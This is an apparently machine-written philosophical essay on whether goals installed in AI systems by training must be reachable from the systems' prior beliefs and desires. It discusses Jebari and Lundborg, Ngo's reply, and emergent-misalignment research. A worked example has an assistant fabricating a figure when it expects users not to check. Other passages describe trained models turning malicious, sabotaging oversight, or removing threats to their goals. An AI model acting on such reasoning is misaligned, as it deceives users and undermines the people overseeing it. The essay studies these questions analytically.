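# Whether a Trained AI System's Goals Must Be Reachable from Its Own Beliefs and Desires

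## What it means for a goal to be reachable

A goal is reachable for an agent if the agent could arrive at it from its present beliefs and desires by rational steps alone. When we explain people's goals in everyday life, we mostly assume that they are reachable. For example, to understand why a friend has started saving money, it is usually enough to know that she wants a house and believes that banks lend only to people with a deposit, because the goal of saving follows from that desire and belief.

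Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems may not fit the pattern. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behaves as it does because training changed a very large number of numerical settings inside it. If training leaves the model with a goal, that goal may not follow from anything the model believed or wanted before. This raises the questions of whether such a goal could be rational and whether we should say the model has it.

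### Beliefs, desires and goals

Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than ordinary speakers do. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that the word often means just a state that motivates. Such a state need not involve a craving or any other feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. In the entry's example, Janet desires a mango if she is ready to go to the fridge, the shop, or anywhere else she thinks she can get one. She may never go, because she wants something else more or is asleep.

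Without the mention of belief, this definition would imply that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do so. It would also imply that a language model that overuses a phrase desires to overuse it. A tendency can count as a desire only if the behaviour changes with the agent's beliefs about what would produce the result.

Other theories tie desire to pleasure or to something's seeming good, and some critics of the action-based theory object that judging something good can motivate a person without any desire. The action-based definition still suits a discussion of machines, because we can apply it without first settling whether a machine feels anything. Jebari and Lundborg adopt it for this purpose in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*.

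Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* retells it. A shopper fills his basket from a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in it. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective must correct his list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the basket has to change. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. Petersson uses another common image, in which beliefs are the map and desires are the choice of destination.

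In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith (1987) tried to say the same thing without a metaphor. In the passage Bromwich quotes, a belief that p tends to disappear when the agent perceives that not p, whereas a desire that p "tends to endure" and disposes the agent to make p true. A thirsty man who sees that his glass is empty stops believing that it is full but still wants it to be. Finding out that the world does not match a desire is no objection to the desire, so it is unclear how evidence could change a desire directly.

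A goal is what a desire aims at when that desire guides the agent's choices. The condition about guidance follows *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which separates goals from desires that may never affect behaviour and from habits that may not be rational. Goals also combine with new knowledge, so someone who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that it helps. Psychologists use this to tell goals from habits in animals. They teach a rat where to find water, move the water, and see whether the rat gives up the old route.

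A final goal matters to an agent for its own sake, and an instrumental goal matters because it serves another goal. Many philosophers call final goals "intrinsic". One goal can be both final and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate case called a realizer desire. Suppose a person wants to be civil, and so she holds her tongue when a drunk wakes her at night. She sees her silence as an instance of civility rather than something that will later cause it. This report groups her wish to keep quiet with the instrumental goals because it still depends on her wish to be civil.

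### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers supply data, let the model produce outputs, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. They do not write out the behaviour they want as instructions.

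Training begins with pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model mainly learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has a broad store of information. It can continue a confession or a confidence trick about equally well, because people have written many examples of both.

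Developers then train the base model further to make it more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers the way they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and the training process scores them. The scores may be based on human preferences or, where a program can check the answer, on whether a proof or piece of code is correct. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

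Suppose that a model in reinforcement learning has to summarise a file it could not open. On one attempt it admits the failure, and on another it invents the contents. The raters prefer the admission, so the algorithm works out which small change to each weight would make the admission more likely, and makes those changes. This calculation requires the outputs, the scores and the weights, but no premise about what the model believes or wants, and the model does not carry it out. In being adjusted, the model does not draw a conclusion from things it accepts, the way a person does when she concludes that she should own up.

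Many recent systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps are the model's reasoning in a fairly ordinary sense, and they can affect training because they help determine which answer the raters see. But the training algorithm still makes the resulting change to the weights. When people use the finished model, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and the model picks up information from a user's message without the training algorithm.

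There are, then, two ways in which a system might come to pursue something new. It might read something in a conversation and work out that a new course of action serves what it already pursues. Or training might change its parameters so that it pursues the new thing afterwards. A goal that came about in the second way is an installed goal. (Training installs most of a model's beliefs too, which is worth remembering before one treats installation as a defect in itself.)

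### A formal definition

The definition below is this text's own, but it uses standard concepts from the theory of artificial agents. For instance, *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent by its beliefs, observations and motivations, together with a ranking of sets of motivations. In this architecture, observations update beliefs, beliefs update goals, and beliefs and goals together update the agent's plans.

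Let an agent's state be S = (B, D), where B contains its beliefs and D its desires. Let T be a set of permitted steps, each a change from one state to another that some theory of rationality counts as rational. A goal g that is not yet in D is reachable from S if a finite series of steps in T leads from S to some state (B′, D′) with g in D′.

Evidence may come from outside the agent. If a user tells an assistant that her deadline has moved, the assistant's response is a step of belief updating, which the definition allows. The definition excludes changes in D that no step in T would license.

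Whether a goal is reachable depends on what T contains. The most cautious choice, the narrow T, allows only two kinds of step: updating beliefs on evidence and adopting means to ends. It matches the doctrine Fehige defines in *Instrumentalism*, which holds that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot.

Even the narrow T needs care, because a goal may be several steps away and small errors compound with each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports two examples from Ryan Millsap, which concern reasons for action but also apply to goals. In the first, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a loaf is a means to that, and baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf, but the giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. The second example raises a more serious problem. Suppose that an agent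 may adopt whatever is necessary for a goal, and also whatever is sufficient for one. If the agent aims to do E, it may adopt the goal of doing E-or-F, whatever F is, because doing E-or-F is necessary for doing E. It may then adopt the goal of doing F, because doing F is sufficient for doing E-or-F. An agent with any single goal could therefore reach every other goal.

To block this, we test each candidate against everything the agent wants, not only the goal one step back. From here on, means-end reasoning adds an option to D only if it has the highest expected utility of those available. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' values to the agent, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

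Under this narrow T, every new goal is instrumental. Belief updating changes B but not D, and means-end reasoning adds a goal only because, given B, it serves something already in D. So however many steps the agent takes, each new goal can be traced back to a desire the agent had at the start. If an agent kept pursuing a means after losing all interest in the end, it would have undergone a kind of change that the narrow T does not include.

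It also follows that, under the narrow T, no goal is reachable if D is empty, because a means has to be a means to something. An agent with no desires could learn every fact and still have no goal. But if T also includes a step from believing that something is good to desiring it, an agent with only beliefs can reach a goal.

At the other extreme, suppose T contains every possible change, including a blow to the head or a rewrite of the parameters. Every goal is then reachable from every state, so requiring goals to be reachable rules none out.

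The dispute over whether goals must be reachable is largely a dispute about T. The older argument between Humeans, who hold that reasoning alone cannot supply new ultimate desires, and the rationalists who oppose them is an example. According to a review of *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, R. Jay Wallace thinks the two camps really disagree about whether a person can have a desire because a belief gives her reason to have it, with no earlier desire in the explanation. That is a disagreement about whether T contains a step from beliefs about value to desires. Bernard Williams, who ties a person's reasons to what she could reach by sound deliberation from what already motivates her, allows more into deliberation than the choice of means. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, do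 not require final goals to have a rational origin.

Belief updating can also be contentious. Boella and colleagues argue that when the evidence leaves an agent with two equally good ways of repairing its beliefs, it may rationally use its goals to choose between them. Their example is a politician who must give up one of two beliefs about how to win re-election and keeps the one that still leaves him something to try. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, which is believing something because one wants it to be true. Whether or not they are right, the result about instrumental goals holds, because a repaired belief can still only point to new means.

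### The honest assistant

Suppose an assistant wants only to complete its users' tasks. Its utility function u assigns 1 to a completed task and 0 to an uncompleted one, and its beliefs are a probability function P. No real language model has P and u written down inside it. The example uses an ideal agent to show each kind of change separately.

A user has asked an assistant for a report, and one of the figures she needs is missing. The assistant can admit the gap or bluff by making up a plausible number. If it admits the gap, it completes the task with probability 0.8. If it bluffs, the probability is 0.9 with a user who does not check figures and 0.3 with a user who does, because she usually finds the made-up number and gives up on the assistant.

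At first the assistant thinks there is a 0.1 chance that this user checks. The expected utility of bluffing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and that of admitting the gap is 0.8, so the assistant bluffs.

Suppose that before the assistant replies, the user corrects a small error in an earlier answer. A user who checks answers is nine times as likely to do this as one who does not. The correction therefore raises the odds that she checks from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 0.5. The expected utility of bluffing falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Admitting the gap is now the better means, so the assistant adopts honesty as an instrumental goal. The belief update and the adoption of the new goal both belong to the narrow T, so honesty was reachable from the assistant's initial beliefs and desires.

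However, the assistant's goal of honesty is conditional. If q is the probability that the user checks the figures, bluffing has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.6q, which is greater than 0.8 whenever q is below one sixth. The assistant would therefore lose the goal if it became convinced that this user never looks at the figures.

No other piece of evidence could have made honesty a final goal. Because u assigns 1 to completion and 0 to everything else, the expected utility of any action is the probability that it completes the task. If an honest reply and a dishonest one are equally likely to complete it, the assistant is indifferent between them, whereas an agent with honesty as a final goal would prefer the honest one. New evidence changes P but not u, so the assistant remains indifferent under every P that makes the two replies equally likely to complete the task.

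A change of u works differently. Suppose developers train the assistant on many conversations, rewarding honest replies, and it ends up with a new utility function u′, which adds 0.3 for an honest reply whether or not the assistant completes the task. The table shows the expected utility of each reply before and after training.

| Probability that the user checks | Admit, under u | Bluff, under u | Admit, under u′ | Bluff, under u′ |
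|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Under u′ the assistant admits the gap at every level of q, even when it is certain that nobody will check. It received no evidence about this user, and its beliefs about her may not have changed. The function u′ also differs from u in more than scale. Utility scales are partly conventional, since, as Abel and Ho note in discussing the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, stretching or shifting all the numbers doesn't change the preferences they represent. But u gives a completed task the same value whether the reply is honest or dishonest, so stretching and shifting u can never make the honest reply better.

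The last row of the table shows that when a user is as likely as not to check, the assistant with u and the assistant with u′ do the same thing. Someone who saw only such conversations could not tell an instrumental goal from an installed final one. Knowing what reward the developers used would not be enough to tell them apart either, because u′ is a supposition about what training produced. The same rewards might have produced a mere habit of admitting gaps, or a better grasp of how often users check.

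A rationalist can reply to the argument about P that if desiring something just is believing it good, the line between P and u is in the wrong place, and evidence about what is good could change what outcomes are worth to the assistant. David Lewis showed that a thesis of this kind, that a rational person is motivated to bring something about to the extent that she believes it good, leads to inconsistencies within a familiar version of decision theory, because rational belief and rational desire change by different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to save the idea by reformulating it, and notes that others doubt that decision theory represents the right things. The example therefore shows what follows for an agent whose utilities stay fixed when its beliefs change, but it does not refute the rationalist. A rationalist who wants a different result has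 to say which further step belongs in T.

### Four claims about unreachable goals

Two people who agree entirely about T could still disagree about what follows when a goal is unreachable. People make at least four different claims about this, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The causal claim is that a system can gain only reachable goals. It concerns what can happen, not whether the result would be rational. As stated, it looks too strong. Jebari and Lundborg, who make a similar claim, say that desires must derive from earlier desires or from an external influence such as a programmer or natural selection. Training by developers seems to be such an influence. If the honest assistant has u′, it is a counterexample to the causal claim under the narrow T, but not to Jebari and Lundborg's claim.

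The present-time claim is that a goal is rational only if it fits the agent's current beliefs and desires, regardless of how the goal came about. Accounts of instrumental rationality often have this form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent goes wrong if it intends an end at a certain time, believes at that time that achieving the end depends on intending the means then, and does not intend the means. Whether a goal satisfies the present-time claim depends on what "fits" means. If the trained assistant's present desires include its desire for honesty, then honesty fits trivially. If we set that desire aside and require the rest of the state to lead to it, honesty as a final goal does not fit under the narrow T. If fitting means only that the goal does not clash with the others, honesty fits, since an agent can want both completed tasks and honest replies and trade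 one against the other, as u′ does.

Coherence is a modest standard. In the encyclopedia's example, a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and he intends to press the button that will start it. His attitudes are coherent, but many philosophers would still say that he has no reason to press the button.

The historical claim is that a goal is rational only if the agent acquired it by permitted steps. To see how this differs from the present-time claim, imagine two assistants that are now exactly alike, both with u′. One got its final goal of honesty from training. The other arrived at the same goal by reflection, using some further step that a permissive T might include. A test based only on the present state must treat both the same, but a historical test can pass the assistant that reflected and fail the one that got its goal from training. The historical claim also differs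 from reachability as defined above, which requires only that the agent could have reached the goal from some earlier state. A goal that came from training might therefore still be reachable.

The attributive claim is that we may attribute only reachable goals to a system. On this view, if no permitted route leads to a final goal of honesty, we should not say that the assistant has one, however it behaves, and should describe what training did in some other way. The claim concerns what counts as having a goal, on which theories of attribution differ, and it does not follow from either of the claims about rationality. People ordinarily say that a man who acquired a desire through hypnosis has the desire, even if they think it irrational of him to act on it. Anyone who accepts the attributive claim will say that the trained assistant has no new final goal, so no experiment on trained systems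 could count against the causal claim that they gain only reachable goals.

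## The claim that new desires come only from old ones

The causal claim, that a system can gain only reachable goals, is the easiest to test of the four claims about unreachable goals. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg defended a version of it in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) to rule out one way AI could become dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a system that was only searching for solutions to a problem. In this scenario, a machine built for a narrow task keeps getting better at processing information and, as a by-product, becomes an agent with aims in the wider world. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the machine would need new desires to become such an agent, and that it has nothing to form them from.

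They leave aside a different danger, that engineers might build a general agent while believing it is a narrow one. They think this is unlikely too, but do not argue for it.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg call an agent general to the extent that it can act in many different kinds of situation. A dog is a general agent and a thermostat is an extremely specialised one. Following Daniel Dennett, they attribute beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict behaviour, so even a thermostat has them. They separate generality from intelligence. They consider AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, superintelligent about chess because it is better than any human at getting the pieces into a winning position. A cat can act in far more situations than AlphaZero but is not superintelligent about any of them.

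On this view, an agent's desires are what make it general. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations, typically by combining with beliefs to produce narrower desires. For example, a rabbit that wants to satisfy its hunger and believes there is tasty salad nearby comes to want to eat the salad. Tomorrow the same hunger may lead it to want something else.

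AlphaZero's desire produces far fewer new desires. It wants to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position according to the rules, not to win chess matches. If it wanted to win matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

The thermostat is narrower still. Jebari and Lundborg say that it wants only to activate the air conditioning when its thermometer registers a certain value, which it does very well. If we said that it wanted the room to be comfortable, we would have to call it stupid, because it turns on the air conditioning in a cool room whenever the sun falls on its thermometer. The desire they attribute to it is too specific to produce another. By contrast, a desire to make as many paper clips as possible is highly productive, since almost any fact might bear on it. If a machine with this desire came to believe that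 people would try to stop it, it would want to remove the threat.

### Why a specialised machine should stay specialised

The next part of the argument rests on direction of fit. Looking out of the window can correct a belief that it is raining, but not a wish for rain. Jebari and Lundborg write that "the world can reinforce my beliefs, but not my desires." They hold that learning requires some kind of reinforcement and that only other desires can reinforce a desire, so an agent left to itself can acquire new desires only from those it already has.

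They add that a desire cannot produce one more productive than itself. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way around. An agent that starts with only unproductive desires will therefore never have productive ones. Such an agent can become better at chess without limit and still not want to make paper clips.

The conclusion covers only what an agent can do by itself, because Jebari and Lundborg make an exception for programmers, natural selection and other external influences. In the abstract of the published version of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, they accept that people could create a general AI agent but deny that a non-general agent could become one through an endogenous process, which they describe as self-improvement.

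The premise about reinforcement is one of two steps that need more support. If "reinforce" means "give evidence for", the world does not reinforce desires, but something outside the agent could still create or strengthen one. In machine learning, reinforcement means changing a system's dispositions according to a reward, which can come from outside the system.

The other is the claim that productivity never increases. This is close to true by definition, since anything the desire to move the pawn might lead to also counts as something the desire for a winning position can lead to. But this makes it hard to say which desires are unproductive to begin with. Suppose a chess program learned that its board exists on a server that someone may switch off. Keeping the server running would now serve its desire for a winning position. Either that desire was productive all along, or something in the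 program's design prevents it from using such a belief, and we could not tell which by watching it play chess.

Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar case, Iron Ore AI. It wants to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it knows so little that its makers mistake it for a specialised machine. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and starts planning to remove them. Jebari and Lundborg reply that such a machine was a general agent from the start, that it does not resemble existing AI, and that probably only someone who wanted a general agent would build one. This reply saves the argument, but it means that we cannot use the argument to judge whether a particular machine is safe until we know how productive its desires are.

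### Self-preservation, evolution and pain

Jebari and Lundborg also answer more direct objections, including one based on an example from the physicist Max Tegmark. In his example, a computer earns a reward for saving sheep in a game where it guides a character through a maze and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the computer learns that a dead character saves no sheep, and so acquires a desire to keep the character alive. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has learned only which sequence of left, right, up and down moves gives the highest score. If it had learned self-preservation, they argue, it would also avoid other digital predators in the maze, and they predict that it would not. Adding a new predator would test this prediction for that one program. A program trained on thousands of mazes with different predators might well avoid the new one.

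Evolution looks like a counterexample, because animals with general desires descend from much simpler organisms. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the organisms did not acquire these desires by themselves. Selection pressure, together with random mutation, acted as a kind of programmer over billions of years. They accept that AI could become more general in the same way without human involvement, though they expect artificial evolution to be slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it.

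A further objection is that animals learn from pain to avoid many kinds of harm, and some AI systems learn from a penalty that resembles pain. Jebari and Lundborg reply that a person who gets hurt learns to avoid a range of similar causes, whereas a program penalized for losing at chess learns only about chess. To make it learn Tetris, someone would have to give it new penalties. This reply assumes that training in a narrow domain has narrow effects, which experiments on language models have since put in doubt.

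### The same idea as a design rule

Jebari and Lundborg were describing what agents can do, but some researchers who build agents from explicit symbols, with beliefs and goals written as logical formulas, had already adopted a similar idea as a design rule. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, attribute the rule to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his collaborators. Under it, an agent adopts a goal or norm only if it believes that doing so would help it achieve goals it already has. If a colleague asks such an agent to fetch a file, the agent does so only if it believes this would serve a goal of its own, such as getting help in return. The rule keeps the agent autonomous, because nobody can give it a goal just by announcing one.

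Other formalisms omit the rule. In Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an agent that receives a request adopts the requested goal unless it has a conflicting one. It keeps the goal until the requester cancels the request or the agent comes to believe that the goal is impossible. If it later decides that this belief was mistaken, it may take the goal up again. When the requests cannot all be achieved together, the agent ranks them by priority and keeps as large a compatible set as it can.

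In this system, nobody has made a request at the start, so the agent has no goals of its own until someone asks it for something. No formula in the system represents a desire to comply with requests. Compliance is part of the axioms that state how goals change, much as a reasoner can tend to draw valid inferences without that tendency being one of its beliefs. In terms of the formal definition, Shapiro and Brewka add a step to T, from "someone asked me for this" to wanting it.

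Even Castelfranchi thinks some goals do not come from older ones. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he writes that only some goals come from reasoning about means or from adopting what somebody else wants. Others are inborn, engineers write some in without giving the agent a choice, and agents can learn new final goals through pleasure and pain. He also allows that an agent may, rarely, adopt another's goal altruistically, without seeking any further advantage. The design rule therefore governs how an agent responds to other agents and leaves open where its own goals came from.

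Botelho and colleagues objected that the rule presupposes existing goals, and tried to build a program that starts with none. They describe an imaginary robot that simply follows instructions to weld panels to car doors and fit the doors to cars. The robot watches its own behaviour and works out that it acts as if it wanted the panels welded and the doors in place. It can then adopt these goals, which for the researchers means shaping its later behaviour to achieve them. If this counts as acquiring a goal, it is a difficult case for Jebari and Lundborg, since the robot seems to get its goal from a belief about itself. They could reply that a programmer wrote the procedure for turning self-descriptions into goals, and that without it the robot would have a theory about its own behaviour but no new goal.

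### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a detailed reply soon after Jebari and Lundborg's article came out. In part of it, he objects to calling AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its own narrow goal. He says the article relies on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which concerns achieving goals in general across a wide range of environments. If success at one's own goals were enough, an agent whose only goal was never to act would be superintelligent, and so would a rock that wanted to behave like a rock. He also sees no point in attributing unproductive desires to a robot vacuum cleaner, since we can just say that its designers built it to clean rooms. But he regards these objections as mainly about terminology, and he agrees that agency and intelligence are different.

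His more serious objection is that the claim leads to a regress. If desires can come only from other desires, each one needs an earlier one. A newly built machine has no desires, so the claim does not explain how an AI gets its first desire in any domain.

Ngo thinks that Jebari and Lundborg conflate two ways of gaining a desire. An agent may form an instrumental desire by thinking about how to satisfy an old one, or something may modify the agent. He gives the example of an AI that learns to play the strategy game StarCraft. It starts with random parameters and no desires, and by the end of training it wants to win. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, has produced this desire without deriving it from anything the AI wanted before.

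Jebari and Lundborg can answer the regress by appealing to their exception, since developers who set up StarCraft training are an external influence. The regress therefore defeats the bare claim that desires come only from desires, but not the qualified version. Ngo responds that researchers describe the trained system in two ways, either as a policy that chooses actions, with a separate optimiser acting on it, or as a single agent that contains both. On either description, there is no general agency at the start, and there may be some at the end if the training environment is complex enough. But the change comes from outside the agent on the first description and from within it on the second. Ngo concludes that whether generality emerges "spontaneously" depends on an arbitrary choice about where the agent ends.

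Ngo anticipates the reply that a random policy together with an optimiser is already a general agent, since the optimiser can adapt the policy to a wide range of circumstances. He answers that Bostrom's own example, evolutionary search, is also an optimiser, so if the reply is right, Bostrom never described a specialised agent becoming general. Ngo also thinks it is a stretch to call such processes general agents, since they are simple and blind, even though they can give rise to general agents.

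The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the choice of boundary with an imaginary agent called DEDRA, who begins with no desires, and a little demon who can edit them. If DEDRA assigns 10 points of desirability to an event but the reward signal is −5 when it happens, the demon adjusts her desires to reduce the mismatch. He does not understand the world or what her desires are about, and follows rules of thumb, such as changing the appeal of whatever she was thinking about at the time. DEDRA and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but DEDRA by herself acts on her desires.

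The boundary isn't quite as arbitrary as Ngo suggests, however. When we ask about reachability, we have a reason to draw it around DEDRA, because she is the one with beliefs about the world and plans based on them. If we included the demon, his edits would happen inside the agent, but they still wouldn't be inferences. A tumour that changes a person's character is inside her head, but she didn't reason her way to the change. Ngo is still right that we can't use the word "endogenous" to draw conclusions about what training can produce.

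The causal claim holds only as a claim about reasoning. An agent that only updates its beliefs and chooses means to its ends will not gain a new final goal, as the honest assistant illustrated. This does not limit what a trained system may come to pursue, because training is the kind of influence that Jebari and Lundborg exempt.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jebari and Lundborg's reply about pain suggested that a system penalized in one domain learns only about that domain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

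*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The cause therefore seems to have been the apparent intention of the assistant that wrote the code, rather than the code itself. Inoculation prompting later applied the same idea in training.

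Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Their standard was stricter than that of Betley's team: an answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

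The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Training rewarded the model when its own answers were inaccurate and showed it no examples of others' bad answers, yet it still became broadly misaligned. In its chain of thought, it sometimes described itself as playing another character, such as a "bad boy". However, when Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. After insecure-code training, fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment.

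These results undermine the assumption that narrow training has only narrow effects. They do not show a specialised agent becoming a general one, since GPT-4o could already respond to almost any topic before the training on bad code. The new dispositions also may not be goals. The definition of desire requires behaviour that changes with beliefs about what would work, and a model that recommends a bank robbery in conversation may have no tendency to bring one about. Sabotage of oversight comes closer to meeting the definition, but most of the tests measured answers to questions. Emergent misalignment counts against a strict causal claim only if at least some of the dispositions are desires.

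### Characters a model can already represent

According to one influential account, training a model on bad code can lead it to give advice about robbing banks because training changes which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues call this the Persona Selection Model, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it. During pre-training, the model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, because this helps it predict what they write. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When developers fine-tune the model on new examples, it moves towards whichever character best explains them. A character who slips vulnerabilities into a beginner's code is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too.

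*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In its version of the account, the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers and gets its values from the fragments, some of which the developers may never have intended.

A made-up example shows how the account explains both the effect and the control. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1:99 that the speaker it should imitate is malicious rather than helpful. A malicious speaker answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code 90% of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 10% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by nine, so after three the odds are 729:99, a probability of about 0.88. If the request instead asks for insecure code for a lesson, both speakers would supply it 90% of the time, and the odds stay at 1:99. Real training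 does not carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar result.

There is good evidence that something like these characters exists inside models before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found one that responded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), internal directions corresponding to particular traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the model after all later training. The researchers infer that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them.

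Nadaf tested the idea by intervening during training. He had a model with 14 billion parameters read identical responses, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. He used the difference in internal activity to find a small set of directions that represented who was speaking, then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without this fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked more than a character. In his version of the insecure-code experiment, the educational control did not lower the rate of misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave such answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained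 on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. This result fits poorly with the view that the speaker's apparent intention makes the difference, although a single model of this size does not settle it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the web documents behind such features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Yet training models directly on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, while training on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. In *Story Imprinting*, by contrast, third-person stories about human characters did change the Assistant. Those characters resembled the Assistant, which may explain the difference, since a model can learn a great deal about villains without learning that the Assistant is one. *Persona-Model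 Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that the Assistant shifts towards darker characters but proposes that the model's ability to represent characters in general also breaks down.

If the character account is broadly right, the malicious goals were in some sense in the model before fine-tuning, but that does not make them reachable. A model can represent a goal as part of the content of B without that goal being able to enter D, as reachability requires. Similarly, a novelist who writes a convincing poisoner knows what a poisoner would want and how he would get it, but her knowledge consists of beliefs about the poisoner. Neither updating those beliefs nor choosing means to her own ends will make her want to poison anyone.

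The character account makes emergent misalignment easier to understand, but it does not provide a series of permitted steps from helpfulness to wanting to do harm. One might object that a language model differs from a novelist because its belief about who is speaking directly determines what it does. If a malicious speaker becomes more probable, the model produces more malicious text, so a change of belief seems to be enough. But no single agent has moved from the old goal to the new one. If the agent is the underlying predictor, its beliefs about the speaker have changed, but it is still doing what it did before (say, producing likely text) and has no new final goal. If the agent is the helpful Assistant, it did not reason its way to malice. A different character replaced it, as when an actor stops playing Hamlet and starts playing Macbeth.

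### Systems that help to train their successors

Jebari and Lundborg's exception works best when the programmer and the machine are clearly separate, and that separation has become less clear. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Both companies say that people supervise the work.

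When a model writes code or training data for its successor, its influence is external to the successor, like a programmer's. But Jebari and Lundborg introduce the self-improvement story with a machine able to improve itself "and/or to create improved versions of itself", so the whole series of models could equally count as one endogenous process.

In the honest assistant example, the assistant's original utility function is u, under which it cares only about completing tasks. With a user who never checks its work, it completes more tasks by bluffing. Now suppose it is helping to design a successor, and users can inspect a successor's utility function before deciding how much work to give it. They will give ten tasks to a successor that values honesty for its own sake, but only six to one that would bluff. With completion rates of 0.8 and 0.9, the honest successor completes 10 × 0.8 = 8 tasks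 on average and the bluffing one completes 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. So the assistant chooses to build a successor with honesty as a final goal.

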